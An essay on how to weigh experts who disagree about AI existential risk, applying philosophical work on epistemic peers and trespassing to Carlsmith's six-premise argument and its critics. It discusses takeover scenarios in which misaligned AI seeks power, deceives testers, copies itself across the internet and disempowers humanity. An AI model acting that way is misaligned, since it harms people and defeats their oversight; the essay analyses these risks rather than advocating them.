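# Who to Trust on Which Part of the AI Risk Argument: Peerhood Question by Question

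## What an epistemic peer is, and what the AI risk argument is made of

People who have thought hard about artificial intelligence disagree about whether it could cause a catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The *concerned camp* puts the chance high and the *sceptical camp* puts it low. The case for worry includes claims about how AI systems behave after training, the nature of agents, the course of the next few decades, and what would count as a loss. Someone who knows one of these subjects well may know little about the rest, so it is hard for an outsider to know whom to believe, or whether to trust the same people on every part of the argument.

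Philosophers treat this kind of problem as part of the epistemology of disagreement, the study of how you should change your mind, if at all, when you learn that someone disagrees with you. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018), philosophers as a group only began to study the topic rigorously in this century. The field's central term is *epistemic peer*, which means someone you judge as likely as you to be right about a given question if the two of you disagree.

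### Peers, superiors and inferiors

Suppose Hale and Moreno are doctors at the same clinic. Hale has treated skin conditions for twenty years. Moreno qualified recently and handles the clinic's drug orders. They examine a patient with a rash, and Hale thinks it is psoriasis while Moreno thinks it is eczema. Both would prescribe the same cream, but Hale thinks a tube costs $20 and Moreno thinks it costs $90.

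From Hale's point of view, Moreno is an *inferior* on the diagnosis, because when they differ about a rash, Hale expects Moreno to be the one who is wrong. Moreno is Hale's *superior* on the price. On another question, such as whether this patient will turn up for the follow-up appointment, Hale may expect each of them to be right about equally often when they differ, which makes Moreno a peer on that question. So there is no useful answer to whether Moreno is Hale's peer in general.

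Hale should take Moreno's word on the price. This is *deference*, adopting another person's opinion on a question in place of your own. If Hale defers on the price but keeps her own view of the rash, that is *partial deference*.

With a peer, many philosophers recommend *conciliation*, which means moving your opinion toward the other person's. In the simplest version, if one peer is 70% confident of a claim and the other is 30% confident, both move to 50%. This averages their confidence in the claim and leaves its content unchanged. If Hale and Moreno had been peers about the price of the tube, conciliation would have each of them give $20 and $90 roughly equal credence, rather than believe that it costs $55, which neither has any reason to accept. Conciliation also doesn't always mean averaging. In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* (2011), David Christensen imagines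 being 92% confident and then learning that a peer, working separately, reached 91%. The peer's result is a check on his own reasoning, so he should probably end up above 92%.

Deference has a mathematical form, which Adam Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, sets out. Let P be Hale's probabilities and P′ any set of probabilities that Moreno might have. Hale treats Moreno as an expert on prices if, for every claim H about prices,

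P(H | Moreno has P′) = P′(H).

If Hale learns that Moreno is 90% sure, Hale becomes 90% sure. If Hale has extra information X, such as a phone call that morning in which the supplier offered a discount, she should adopt the probability that Moreno would have after hearing about the call, P′(H | X).

Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable. He would believe his weather forecaster about snow, but if she predicted a rain of eggplants, he would conclude she had gone mad. He also concedes that the boundary around a subject is only approximate, because almost any sort of evidence could bear on the weather. The same difficulty arises with AI. An outsider may mean to defer to engineers only about when powerful systems will arrive, but the engineers' dates may depend on their views about investment and regulation.

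### Equal evidence or equal chances

Elga defines a peer as someone equally likely to be right. Thomas Kelly (2006), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, instead counts two people as peers on a question if they are equally familiar with the relevant evidence and arguments, and equal in general virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias. He too ties peerhood to a subject. His example is a person who finds it hard to be objective about the quality of his own work, and so has reason to defer to a colleague without that difficulty.

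Two people can be peers under one definition but not the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which you are very confident that global warming is happening and think that Taylor knows the facts about as well as you do. Before hearing Taylor's opinion, you would say you are both equally likely to judge the matter correctly. But you also think that if Taylor turned out to deny global warming, there would be a 95% chance that you were right and Taylor was wrong. Taylor has the same evidence and ability as you but is not your peer in Elga's sense. By contrast, suppose two students, Janice and Danny, have often got different answers to the same mathematics problem. In those disputes, Janice was right 40% of the time, Danny was right 40% of the time, and both were wrong the rest of the time. That record makes them peers by Elga's test.

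Elga's test suits the AI debate better. An engineer who has trained models for ten years and an economist who has studied earlier technologies have different evidence, so on a strict reading of Kelly's conditions they could hardly ever be peers. Kelly grants that on a demanding enough standard perhaps no two people are peers about anything, though he thinks everyday standards are looser. Under Elga's test, the engineer and the economist can be peers if their different strengths balance out. The test also directly addresses the outsider's question of who is more likely to be right. Its drawback, as Taylor's case shows, is that someone confident enough can deny peerhood to anyone who disagrees.

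Kelly and Elga also disagree about how far you should move toward a peer's opinion, so identifying a peer doesn't settle that question. Elga thinks you must give a peer's opinion the same weight as your own. He asks you to imagine judging a long series of horse races alongside a friend you consider a peer, without ever learning the official results. If you were entitled to be 70% confident that you were right each time you disagreed, you would end up almost certain that you had the better record, even though you had checked nothing except your own opinions. Kelly thinks that once you have examined the evidence thoroughly, a peer's disagreement need not change your view at all.

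### Judging the other person on separate grounds

Hale could dismiss any challenge to her diagnosis by reasoning that it is psoriasis, so Moreno is wrong to think it is eczema and she can ignore him. Christensen proposes a principle, Independence, to rule this out. When you assess how much another person's belief should count against your own, you should do it in a way that "doesn't rely on the reasoning behind" your initial belief. Hale may point out that Moreno has been awake for twenty hours, or that the lab has sided with her in most of their past disputes, but she may not count the present disagreement itself against him.

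Kelly objects that conciliation under this rule throws evidence away. Suppose the evidence really supports a probability of 20%. One person reads it correctly and arrives at 20%, a peer misreads it and arrives at 80%, and they both move to 50%. The first person seems to gain nothing from having read the evidence correctly. Christensen replies that conciliation is the right response to one piece of evidence, the news that a peer disagrees. It isn't meant to correct earlier mistakes, and the person who started at 80% still has good reason to re-examine the evidence. The reply seems right, but it means that if both camps have misread the evidence about AI, a compromise between them won't correct the misreading.

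Suppose you and a friend split a modest restaurant bill, and you get $28 while your friend gets $280. Elga thinks you may favour your own answer, and that this respects the spirit of the rule, because even before doing the sum you would have expected that a friend whose answer struck you as insane had probably slipped. But he adds that this advantage can disappear if your friend finds your answer just as insane, especially if past disputes of that sort have gone each way about half the time. People in the two AI camps often find each other's estimates absurd, and they have no settled cases of AI catastrophe from which to learn how such disputes turn out.

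Independence remains contested. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) presents new counterexamples to Christensen's wording and a revised principle designed to avoid them. But some version of the requirement is hard to do without, because without one each camp could rank the other as inferior simply for disagreeing.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Asking who is a peer on which part of the AI risk argument requires first dividing the argument into parts. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, divided it into six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) and put a probability on each.

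The premises concern what he calls APS systems, for "advanced", "planning" and "strategically aware". An APS system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans using a model of the world that includes a reasonably accurate picture of what gaining power over people would achieve. He is concerned that a problem with such a system's objectives could lead it to seek power in ways nobody intended.

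| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith's 2021 figure | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines: building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
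| 4. High-impact failures: some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage between them | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. Disempowerment: the problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. Catastrophe: this loss drastically reduces the value of the future open to civilisation | 95% | 5.1% |

The total is about 5%. Every premise after the first is a *conditional premise*, meaning that Carlsmith judges its probability assuming the earlier ones are true. His 40% for disempowerment is therefore the chance that humanity loses power by 2070 in a world where misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, which he compares to about six Hurricane Katrinas. Somebody who thinks the overall chance of disempowerment is 3% cannot write 3% in the fifth row, because that would count their doubts about premises 1 to 4 twice.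 A sceptic who rejects premise 3 still has to answer the next three as if it were true, which is hard to do honestly.

Carlsmith acknowledges that his numbers are rough. With low-end and high-end guesses for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was considering that day. He warns that people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so a longer list of premises lowers the product. As a check, he compressed the argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, though he admits that he was already used to his first answer. He also regards the product as a lower bound, since AI could cause such a catastrophe without every premise being true, and would add a percentage point or two for that.

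These are his figures from April 2021. In a May 2022 note he raised the total to above 10% but did not change the figures for the separate premises. The 65% for timelines is probably the most outdated, since he set it well before the present generation of AI agents. He had invited readers to substitute their own forecasts.

### Four kinds of claim

The premises call for different kinds of knowledge: *facts about machine learning*, *concepts about agents*, *forecasts* and *values*. Disempowerment is the closest to a pure forecast, since it depends on whether governments and companies would respond effectively after a series of disasters. Timelines is also mostly a forecast, and Carlsmith bases his estimate on his own view of AI progress, investigations at Open Philanthropy and expert opinion.

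The difficulty of alignment involves two kinds of question. The first is about machine learning. Developers select systems that behave well on some measure without directly controlling or understanding what those systems aim at, and Carlsmith thinks this makes full alignment hard. He also thinks it plausible that training strongly against visible power-seeking would help a lot, which researchers can investigate by experiment. The second is about *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as power and self-preservation.

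David Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) shows how easy it is to confuse the conceptual part of the argument with the factual part. Thorstad observes that money would help him with many of his goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. You can work out that power is useful for most goals by thinking about agents in general. But you need to know about machine learning to judge whether a given AI system would pursue power at the expense of everything else, because that depends on what it learned in training.

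Thorstad also points out that instrumental convergence supports both alignment difficulty and high-impact failures. This makes Independence more demanding. Someone who doubts instrumental convergence has to set that doubt aside when judging how far to trust a colleague on high-impact failures, even if the doubt first arose over alignment difficulty. The high-impact failures claim is also a forecast about warning signs and about how cautious the many companies and states that deploy AI will be.

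Carlsmith's 20% doubt about the Incentives premise comes largely from uncertainty about whether the work requires an agent, rather than from economics. Collections of specialised tools might do the work without adding up to an agent, and he distrusts his own intuition that certain tasks obviously require one. The premise about catastrophe depends on what agents are like as well as on value judgments. Most of the objections Thorstad lists are ethical, for example that adding extra people does not make the world better. But Carlsmith considers another reason for optimism, that intelligent systems might tend to arrive at similar goals whatever their starting point, and he doubts it.

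The sorting depends somewhat on how one divides the argument into premises. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) has a separate premise for situational awareness, meaning that some AI systems know that they are AI systems and whether they are still in training. Researchers can test existing models for that. Carlsmith's nearest equivalent, strategic awareness, is part of his definition of an APS system, so a reader could easily take it for part of the timelines forecast.

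### Who is in the two camps

People in the same profession can fall into either the concerned or the sceptical camp. Among philosophers, Carlsmith is concerned and Thorstad is sceptical. Thorstad counts the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell among those who have expressed serious concern. Employers are also a poor guide. When Carlsmith moved to the AI company Anthropic in November 2025, he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was substantially more worried about existential risk from misalignment than the median view there. There is also no agreed percentage that separates the camps. Carlsmith called the risk "disturbingly substantive" when his estimate was still 5%, which another reader might find reassuring.

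Members of opposite camps also don't have to disagree about everything. Someone who accepts all of Carlsmith's other 2021 figures but puts disempowerment at 2% instead of 40% gets a total of about 0.25%.

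## The view that the camps should be ranked subclaim by subclaim

One view is that you should assess the concerned and sceptical camps on AI risk one question at a time, as Hale does with Moreno. The questions are the *subclaims* of the argument for catastrophe, such as Carlsmith's six premises. For each one, you ask which camp is more likely to be right, and you defer, conciliate or stand firm on that subclaim alone.

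On this view, the camps should be ranked subclaim by subclaim because people are good judges of the few subjects they have studied, and the AI risk argument draws on several subjects. Anyone who ranks the camps only once, overall, will therefore trust the winning camp over the others even on subjects that it knows little about and they know well.

Suppose an engineer and a political scientist disagree about twenty yes-or-no questions, ten about machine learning and ten about governments. The engineer is right about eight of the machine-learning questions and three of the government questions, so the political scientist is right about two of the machine-learning questions and seven of the government ones. The engineer is right more often overall, but you would get 15 answers right by following each of them on their own subject, compared with 11 by following the engineer on everything.

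Almost everyone with a view about AI risk defers to others on some of it. To avoid this, you would have to master all the subjects yourself, and how trained systems behave, when powerful ones will arrive and how states would respond to a disaster could each take up a career. Most people have to form an opinion sooner than that.

### Experts outside their own field

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne's *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019) gives the fullest defence of the idea that competence is narrow. An epistemic trespasser is an expert in one field who passes judgment in another where they lack competence. His leading example is Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Medical researchers tested the claim and found no such effect.

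Ballantyne counts any set of questions as a field, even an extremely small one, so a single subclaim of the AI risk argument can be a field. An expert in a field has enough of the relevant evidence to answer its questions responsibly and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. Someone can therefore be an expert on whether training removes power-seeking behaviour without being an expert on how governments handle emergencies.

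Answering many questions requires evidence, skills or both from more than one field, and Ballantyne calls these questions *hybridized*. To find out what caused the extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, for example, you need palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Whether AI will cause a catastrophe is also a hybridized question, and so are some of the smaller questions within it. If an AI system deceives its testers, you need training in machine learning to tell whether the experiment was sound, and some philosophy to say whether deceiving them means the system has a goal.

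Ballantyne argues that experts who realise they are trespassing have reason to become less confident, unless they have a good defence. He considers three. They might say that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, but he thinks this is easier to assert than to know, since judging a field worthless usually takes some knowledge of it. They might say that their own evidence already settles the matter, but then they have to explain why the debate is still going on. Or they might say that their skills carry over, which depends on psychological evidence that he finds discouraging.

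One could object that a mechanic with a quick and reliable test for an engine fault can ignore a slower test without knowing what it would show. Perhaps an engineer can ignore philosophy for the same reason. Ballantyne answers that the mechanic knows the quick test is enough, whereas someone who admits that a question is hybridized has admitted that one field's resources may not be enough to answer it. This answer works only against engineers who admit that the question is hybridized, and many don't.

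### Engineering and philosophy

In *More Is Different for AI* (2022), the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt describes two approaches to AI risk. In the Engineering approach, researchers start from existing or past systems and look for problems that are already serious or likely to get worse. In the Philosophy approach, they consider the limit of very advanced systems, using thought experiments that would be implausible for present ones, such as Nick Bostrom's machine that makes paperclips at the expense of everything else.

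Both camps think misaligned objectives are an important problem that will probably get worse. Engineering bases this on cases like Facebook's recommender system and Philosophy on conceptual arguments, and Philosophy is more confident that the problem could threaten humanity's existence. They also agree that it matters how systems behave in situations unlike their training. But Philosophy tends to think more data will fix the problems with self-driving cars, and worries more about situations where humans couldn't provide the right data even in principle.

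According to Steinhardt, people strongly committed to Engineering tend to think Philosophy is confused and ungrounded, while those strongly committed to Philosophy tend to think most engineering work has little to do with long-term safety. Each group is using Ballantyne's first defence, that the other field has nothing relevant to offer. They can't both be right, and Steinhardt thinks neither is. He argues that most machine-learning researchers underrate Philosophy, that the Philosophy camp underrates data, and that neither approach is satisfactory alone.

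In *Anchor Weights for ML* he also gives numerical weights to different bases for prediction. Current machine-learning systems get 4, complex systems 3 and thought experiments 2, with smaller weights for others, such as evolution and the economy. He adds that the weight he would use depends on the particular question, which is a small-scale version of the subclaim view. For example, thought experiments might deserve most of the weight on whether a capable agent would resist being switched off, and hardly any on what next year's chips will cost.

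These weights are Steinhardt's judgment, though. A reader of *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, another post in the series, asked for evidence that the philosophical approach had ever predicted better. The reply was that the two approaches have contrasting strengths, and that predictions should rely on a mix closer to half of each than to 95% empiricism. The reader's question was fair, and anyone who wants to rank the camps on a subclaim has to answer a version of it.

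Steinhardt's approaches are ways of working, while the camps are groups of people who share a conclusion. Someone can reach a high estimate of the risk from experiments, or a low one from thought experiments. So showing that Engineering is the better guide to some subclaim would not by itself show which camp to trust on it.

### Retreating to narrower questions

Experts who don't want to trespass on another field can learn it, as the philosopher Alfred Mele did when neuroscientists began to claim that free will was an illusion. Or they can stop holding confident opinions on the hybridized question and answer only the narrower questions within it that fall in their own field. On the subclaim view, everyone in the AI debate should take the second option, and their answers should then be combined.

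Ballantyne points out that narrowing the question works only if each narrower question belongs to a single field. A philosopher might stop judging whether humans are free and judge only whether freedom is compatible with determinism. But that question now draws on experiments about people's intuitions and on work about the laws of nature, so it is hybridized too. The AI argument has the same problem. No profession covers everything that Carlsmith's premise about high-impact failures depends on, so you would have to divide the premise again before ranking anyone on it, and perhaps divide the pieces too.

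Conditional premises help somewhat. In a footnote, Ballantyne counts claims of the form "if another field establishes X, then Y follows" as part of the expert's own field. A political scientist who knows nothing about neural networks can therefore judge whether governments would regain control if AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage. But the political scientist has to picture that situation accurately. Governments would need to respond differently to systems that copy themselves across the internet than to systems in one company's data centre, and judging which is more likely takes technical knowledge.

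Ballantyne suspects that we have to trespass into other fields to answer most important questions, and that perhaps we should never do it alone. If a colleague from the other field tests your answer and thinks it sounds right, your view becomes more reasonable. He compares this to an easement, the legal right to cross someone else's land. He leaves open how you could tell whether your colleague is representative of the field. That is a serious gap in the AI debate, because philosophers, whether concerned or sceptical, can easily find an engineer who shares their view to approve the technical parts.

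### When crossing a boundary is reasonable

Joshua DiPaolo (2022) thinks that an account of trespassing should explain why it is wrong even when trespassers don't acknowledge doing it. On his account, trespassing is an abuse of expert authority that neglects the vulnerability of novices. The Prindle Institute (2023), an ethics centre, gives the example of the film director James Cameron, who referred to *The Terminator* when asked whether AI was an existential risk: "I warned you guys in 1984, and you didn't listen". Few people would take a director for an expert on AI. A famous machine-learning researcher who predicts how parliaments will behave is more likely to mislead, because the audience may not notice that the subject has changed.

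DiPaolo's account explains why speakers should be careful, but not whom you should believe. A researcher who oversteps in talking about parliaments may still know more about them than you do, and would then be your superior on that question in Elga's sense.

In *Epistemic neighbors*, Jamie Carlin Watson (2022) argues that crossing into another field is justified more often than Ballantyne allows. Watson, a clinical ethicist, thinks competence comes in degrees. Fields also overlap, and some lie entirely inside others, so training in one often gives you some competence in another. A lung specialist knows a good deal of pharmacology and can reasonably tell a pharmacist, "That's not right!" Watson calls this *epistemic neighborliness*, and thinks experts should presume that someone from a neighbouring field is welcome.

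Watson also reports a case in which help came from people much further outside the field. InnoCentive, a company founded by the drug maker Eli Lilly, posted online 21 problems that Lilly's chemists had failed to solve. Outsiders solved just over a third, including one solved by a chemical patent lawyer. He doesn't treat this as a model for ordinary cooperation, partly because most of the problems stayed unsolved. It also helped that Lilly's chemists could check the answers, which nobody can do in the same way for a proposed answer about the 2060s.

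Watson's correction improves the subclaim view by making standing on a subclaim a matter of degree rather than all or nothing. A machine-learning researcher can have a lot of standing on how training works, some on when powerful systems will arrive, and very little on whether a smaller future population would be a tragedy.

One of Watson's examples is harder for the view to explain. An oncologist recommends a bone marrow transplant, but the haematologist in charge rejects the advice, knowing that the patient can't absorb enough nutrition to qualify. The oncologist is the better judge of cancer, but the haematologist is right to overrule because they understand the whole case better. A defender of the subclaim view can say that which treatment this patient should have is a further question, and that the haematologist ranks higher on it. That seems correct, but then the AI argument also needs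 a ranking of how well people fit its parts together, which a list of premises doesn't include.

### From narrow training to narrow reliability

This view depends on the assumption that people trained in one subject are reliable mainly about that subject. Ballantyne supports this assumption with experiments on the transfer of learning. In a 1941 study, which repeated one from 1908, schoolboys fired BB guns at an underwater target. The experimenters explained refraction to some of the boys beforehand, and those boys needed fewer shots to hit the target when its depth changed. So knowledge can carry over to a similar task, but in another experiment, people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve the same puzzle when it was about warfare.

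In the most relevant of these studies, from 1991, Samuel Wineburg asked historians and high school students to explain what happened at the Battle of Lexington using fragmentary and inconsistent documents. Specialists in American history did best, followed by historians of other subjects and then the students. This result fits better with Watson's view that competence fades with distance from one's field than with the view that it stops at the field's boundary. Ballantyne and David Dunning likewise write in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf* that people's skills are less likely to work the further they stray from their own field.

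Even so, the experiments don't fully support the view. They show that skill weakens outside a person's field, but not that everyone is reliable inside it. Ballantyne thinks expertise requires good evidence and skill but doesn't guarantee true beliefs, so he counts Newton as an expert on the physics of his day, although many of Newton's views were mistaken. An AI researcher could be an expert by that standard and still be no better than a layperson at predicting when a given capability will arrive.

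The experiments also compare insiders with outsiders, and on some subclaims there may be no insiders. Nobody has experience of a world in which AI systems have done a trillion dollars of damage, so the engineer, the political scientist and the philosopher are all somewhat outside their expertise on that subclaim, and a generalist with good judgment might do as well as any of them. The assumption is therefore fairly safe for facts about machine learning, where researchers can run an experiment and find out that they were wrong, but much less safe for forecasts of unprecedented events.

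Neil Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that outsiders to a field have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers think. But they nearly always lack a sense of whom to defer to and how cautiously to dissent, which comes from long experience in the field. A philosopher may understand every step of a paper on deceptive AI systems without knowing that specialists distrust its method.

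### What the view still has to supply

Anyone who recommends ranking the camps subclaim by subclaim first needs a way to sort the subclaims by the kind of competence each requires, and to decide when to stop dividing them. This method should also allow for subclaims on which ranking may be the wrong response, since Carlsmith, for one, refuses to defer on his last premise.

The view then needs evidence beyond job titles about who is better on each subclaim, such as surveys of what people in each camp know or records of their past predictions. In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economics blogger Noah Smith objects to Ballantyne that expert communities decide for themselves who counts as an expert, so it isn't always clear who is trespassing on whom. If AI safety researchers decide who is an expert on AI safety, sceptics will look like trespassers however good their arguments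 are.

Splitting your trust on weak evidence can leave you with more wrong answers than following one person throughout. If you match the engineer and the political scientist in the earlier example to the wrong subjects, you get only 5 answers right out of 20, compared with 11 if you follow the engineer throughout. With those numbers, splitting your trust should get you more right answers only if you are more than 60% sure that you have matched them correctly.

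Philosophers disagree about whether an outsider can be that sure. Levy's *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) examines five signs of a trustworthy expert that Alvin Goldman proposed: skill in debate, the agreement of other experts, appraisal by people who assess experts, freedom from bias, and track record. Levy argues that in a lasting dispute you need expertise to apply any of them. To know how much weight to give a consensus, for example, you have to know whether its members reached it independently or copied one another in an unhealthy way, and that differs from field to field. Mark Satta, in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (2022), is more hopeful and thinks judges and jurors can often recognise a trespassing witness from credentials and track record. But courts usually deal with established professions, and few of those cover the most speculative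 subclaims in the AI debate.

Watson suggests that outsiders consult what he calls a council of trust, a group of experts from different but neighbouring fields who are free to disagree. He admits that people tend to pick members who share their biases, and that councils help little with new problems. His example is the coronavirus in 2020, when even virologists didn't yet know how it spread, and AI catastrophe is at least as new a problem.

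Finally, the view needs a rule for combining opinions taken from different experts. Suppose you defer to a concerned engineer on how likely serious failures are, and to a sceptical political scientist on whether humanity would recover from them. The engineer may have in mind failures that spread through thousands of systems at once, while the political scientist imagines a series of separate accidents. If you multiply their probabilities, the result applies to a scenario that neither expert had in mind. To avoid this, you would have to ask the political scientist about the engineer's kind of failure, and they might think recovery from it much less likely.

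## The view that only the overall conclusions should be weighed

You could leave the question undivided, asking each person for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe and combining the answers, with more weight given to people with better judgment. This method, *whole-conclusion weighing*, avoids combining experts who have different scenarios in mind, and you don't have to rank anyone on the separate subclaims.

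### What an overall estimate contains

Suppose Dunn and Petrov both think, for different reasons, that there is a 9% chance that alignment turns out to be hard and serious failures follow. Dunn thinks alignment is 90% likely to be hard, but that if it is, the difficulty will be so obvious that developers will hold back, leaving only a 10% chance of serious failures. Petrov thinks alignment is only 10% likely to be hard, but that if it is, the problems will be well hidden and there will be a 90% chance of serious failures.

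If you defer to Dunn on alignment and to Petrov on failures, you get 81%, and if you do the reverse, you get 1%. Neither believes anything close to either figure. Making the premises conditional doesn't prevent this. Petrov's 90% is already conditional on alignment being hard, but he means a different kind of difficulty than Dunn does. Each considered how their own answers fit together when making an overall estimate, and you lose that when you take one answer from each.

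Gregory Lewis, a doctor who studies biological risks, makes a related argument in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017). He describes people's probabilities as "very compressed summaries" of everything they think bears on a question. He imagines Adam, who is 80% sure that a tree is an oak, and his peer Beatrice, who is 40% sure. An outsider who knows nothing about the tree should say 60%, and Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should too. If Adam then moves back up because the leaf shapes convince him, he counts the leaves twice, since they were already part of his 80%. Similarly, if you average a sceptic's 2% with your own estimate of AI risk and then raise the result because of instrumental convergence, you count that argument twice.

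Good judgment may also be fairly general. Lewis would give extra weight to people who are more intelligent or have good forecasting records, although he thinks the most common reason to defer to someone is that they know the subject. If much of people's accuracy comes from general habits, such as noticing their own biases or remembering how rarely dramatic predictions come true, the same people will tend to do better on every premise. You would also have more evidence for ranking them, because their records on other subjects would count. A forecaster may have made hundreds of predictions that have since been resolved, even if none were about power-seeking AI.

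Averaging many people's estimates can also help. If people guess the number of sweets in a jar and their errors are independent, the average of ten guesses is typically off by about a third as much as a single guess. Estimates of AI risk are much less independent, because people in each camp read the same arguments and one another's numbers. Lewis shows how this dependence distorts an average. Suppose Charlie also starts at 40%. The three original opinions average 53%, but if Beatrice has already moved to 60% to take account of Adam, the average rises to 60%. Lewis therefore wants people to report what they think from their own assessment separately from what they believe after considering everyone else's opinions. Published estimates of AI risk often don't make clear which kind they are.

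### When disagreement justifies demoting a peer

Lewis, like Elga, would give your own opinion no more weight than a peer's. You may be tempted to avoid this rule by deciding that the people who disagree with you aren't your peers, so he would have you first ask, "How are you better?"

Experts' poor forecasting record isn't enough reason to stop deferring to them unless yours is better. Nor is their bias, if you may be biased in the same way. Sceptics can point out that people often go into AI safety because they are already worried, and the concerned camp can point out that many engineers earn their living by building AI, but neither observation shows that the person making it is less biased. Even if only the experts are biased, they may know so much more than you that they are still more reliable. And if you do discredit one group of experts, there may be another you ought to defer to.

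Like Christensen, Lewis thinks you shouldn't count the disagreement itself against the other person. He thinks you should instead lower your confidence in your own reasons, even if this means moving toward sceptical AI researchers whose arguments seem weak to you.

If a friend denies an obvious truth, you can trust her less on that question as well as the next one, because nearly everyone else silently agrees with you and their agreement is separate evidence against her. None of Carlsmith's premises has that kind of support, so the example doesn't show that you can trust someone less on a premise just because she disagrees with you about it.

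Ranking people subclaim by subclaim makes it easier to demote someone unfairly. Someone in the concerned camp who respects a sceptic's general judgment can still decide that the sceptic is weak on alignment, the topic on which they disagree. A single ranking based on general ability and past record makes this harder.

But Lewis's rule, which is to give other people's opinions a lot of weight, applies to any belief, including a belief about one premise. You could apply it separately to each of Carlsmith's six premises.

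### Who divides the question

Whoever divides a question also influences who counts as an expert on it. Lewis imagines someone in the early 1940s asking whether explosives many orders of magnitude more powerful would soon exist. Explosives experts would generally have said no, and the physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. Similarly, whether humanity could regain control after an AI disaster might be a question for political scientists, computer security specialists or AI researchers, depending on how you describe it. If an argument has six premises, you can choose the description that suits your side six times. If you weigh only the overall conclusion, you choose just once, but the choice is hard because no profession studies AI catastrophe as a whole.

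The number of premises matters too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), warns that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more of them. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, shows that adding premises can also make the risk look higher. To survive superintelligent AI for a century, humanity has to survive it in 2026, then in 2027, and so on. Even with a 99% chance of surviving each year, there is a 63% chance that AI kills everyone within a hundred years.

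### The multiple-stage fallacy

The most common objection to dividing the argument is that multiplying the probabilities of its parts gives too low an answer, even when nobody is trying to bias the result. Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* starts from a forecast the statistician Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave about 75%.

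Yudkowsky describes three mistakes. People don't assume the earlier stages have happened when they judge each one, or they do but don't adjust their estimates enough. They forget that the outcome could happen without every listed stage. They also avoid extreme probabilities, a mistake Carlsmith himself warned about.

Suppose a new drug has to pass five trials. Half of new drugs work, and these have a 90% chance of passing each trial, while the others have a 10% chance. Before any trials, the drug has a 50% chance of passing any one of them. Once it has passed the first, it probably works, so its chance of passing the next is 82%.

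| Trial | Judged separately | Conditional, but cautious | Conditional and accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 70% | 82% |
| 3 | 50% | 70% | 89% |
| 4 | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| 5 | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Chance of passing all five | 3% | 12% | 30% |

Someone who ignores the correlation between trials gets an answer ten times too low, and someone who allows for it but thinks 90% sounds overconfident still gets an answer that is too low by more than half. If regulators sometimes approve a drug after four trials, the drug's chance of approval is higher than 30%.

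### Soares, Kokotajlo and Lifland on Carlsmith's estimate

Nate Soares of MIRI thinks this fallacy may account for most of Carlsmith's 5%. His *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* points out that if you try to sound reasonably uncertain about each of n premises, the product of your probabilities drifts toward 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.5% for six premises and 12.5% for three, and 5% lies between them. Soares's own estimate was at least 77%, from three premises that he put at 85%, 95% and 95%. When he assigned probabilities to all six of Carlsmith's premises, he got 69%, and he took the drop as a sign that he was making the same mistake.

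Soares also gives a reason to expect correlation. He thinks few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but not to kill everyone, so if AI did that much damage, it would probably go on to kill everyone. Carlsmith had some sympathy with this and considered revising his figure for disempowerment.

*Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* collects responses that Open Philanthropy commissioned. One reviewer, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, shared the worry about the multiple-stage fallacy. His figures for the six premises multiply to about 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. He also argued that even minimal deference to pessimists should raise the estimate. For example, if you give a tenth of the weight to someone whose estimate is 77% and the rest to someone whose estimate is zero, the weighted average is nearly 8%, which is above Carlsmith's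 overall estimate. Carlsmith suggested to Soares an argument with two steps, the chance of human-level AI by 2070 and the chance that MIRI's pessimists are right about what would follow. The second step is close to weighing whole conclusions.

The forecaster Eli Lifland, another reviewer, complained that Carlsmith frames the task as avoiding catastrophe when he should frame it as reaching safety. Board-game players often think in terms of win conditions, positions from which they are likely to win. For AI, a win condition would be a state in which nobody can deploy a system that disempowers humanity. Lifland thinks Carlsmith's framing leads readers to ask whether some particular system would take over and to forget how many developers would have to avoid building one. If twenty developers each have an independent 95% chance of staying safe, the chance that all of them do is 36%. But this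 calculation may be wrong to assume independence, because developers who share safety methods would tend to succeed or fail together.

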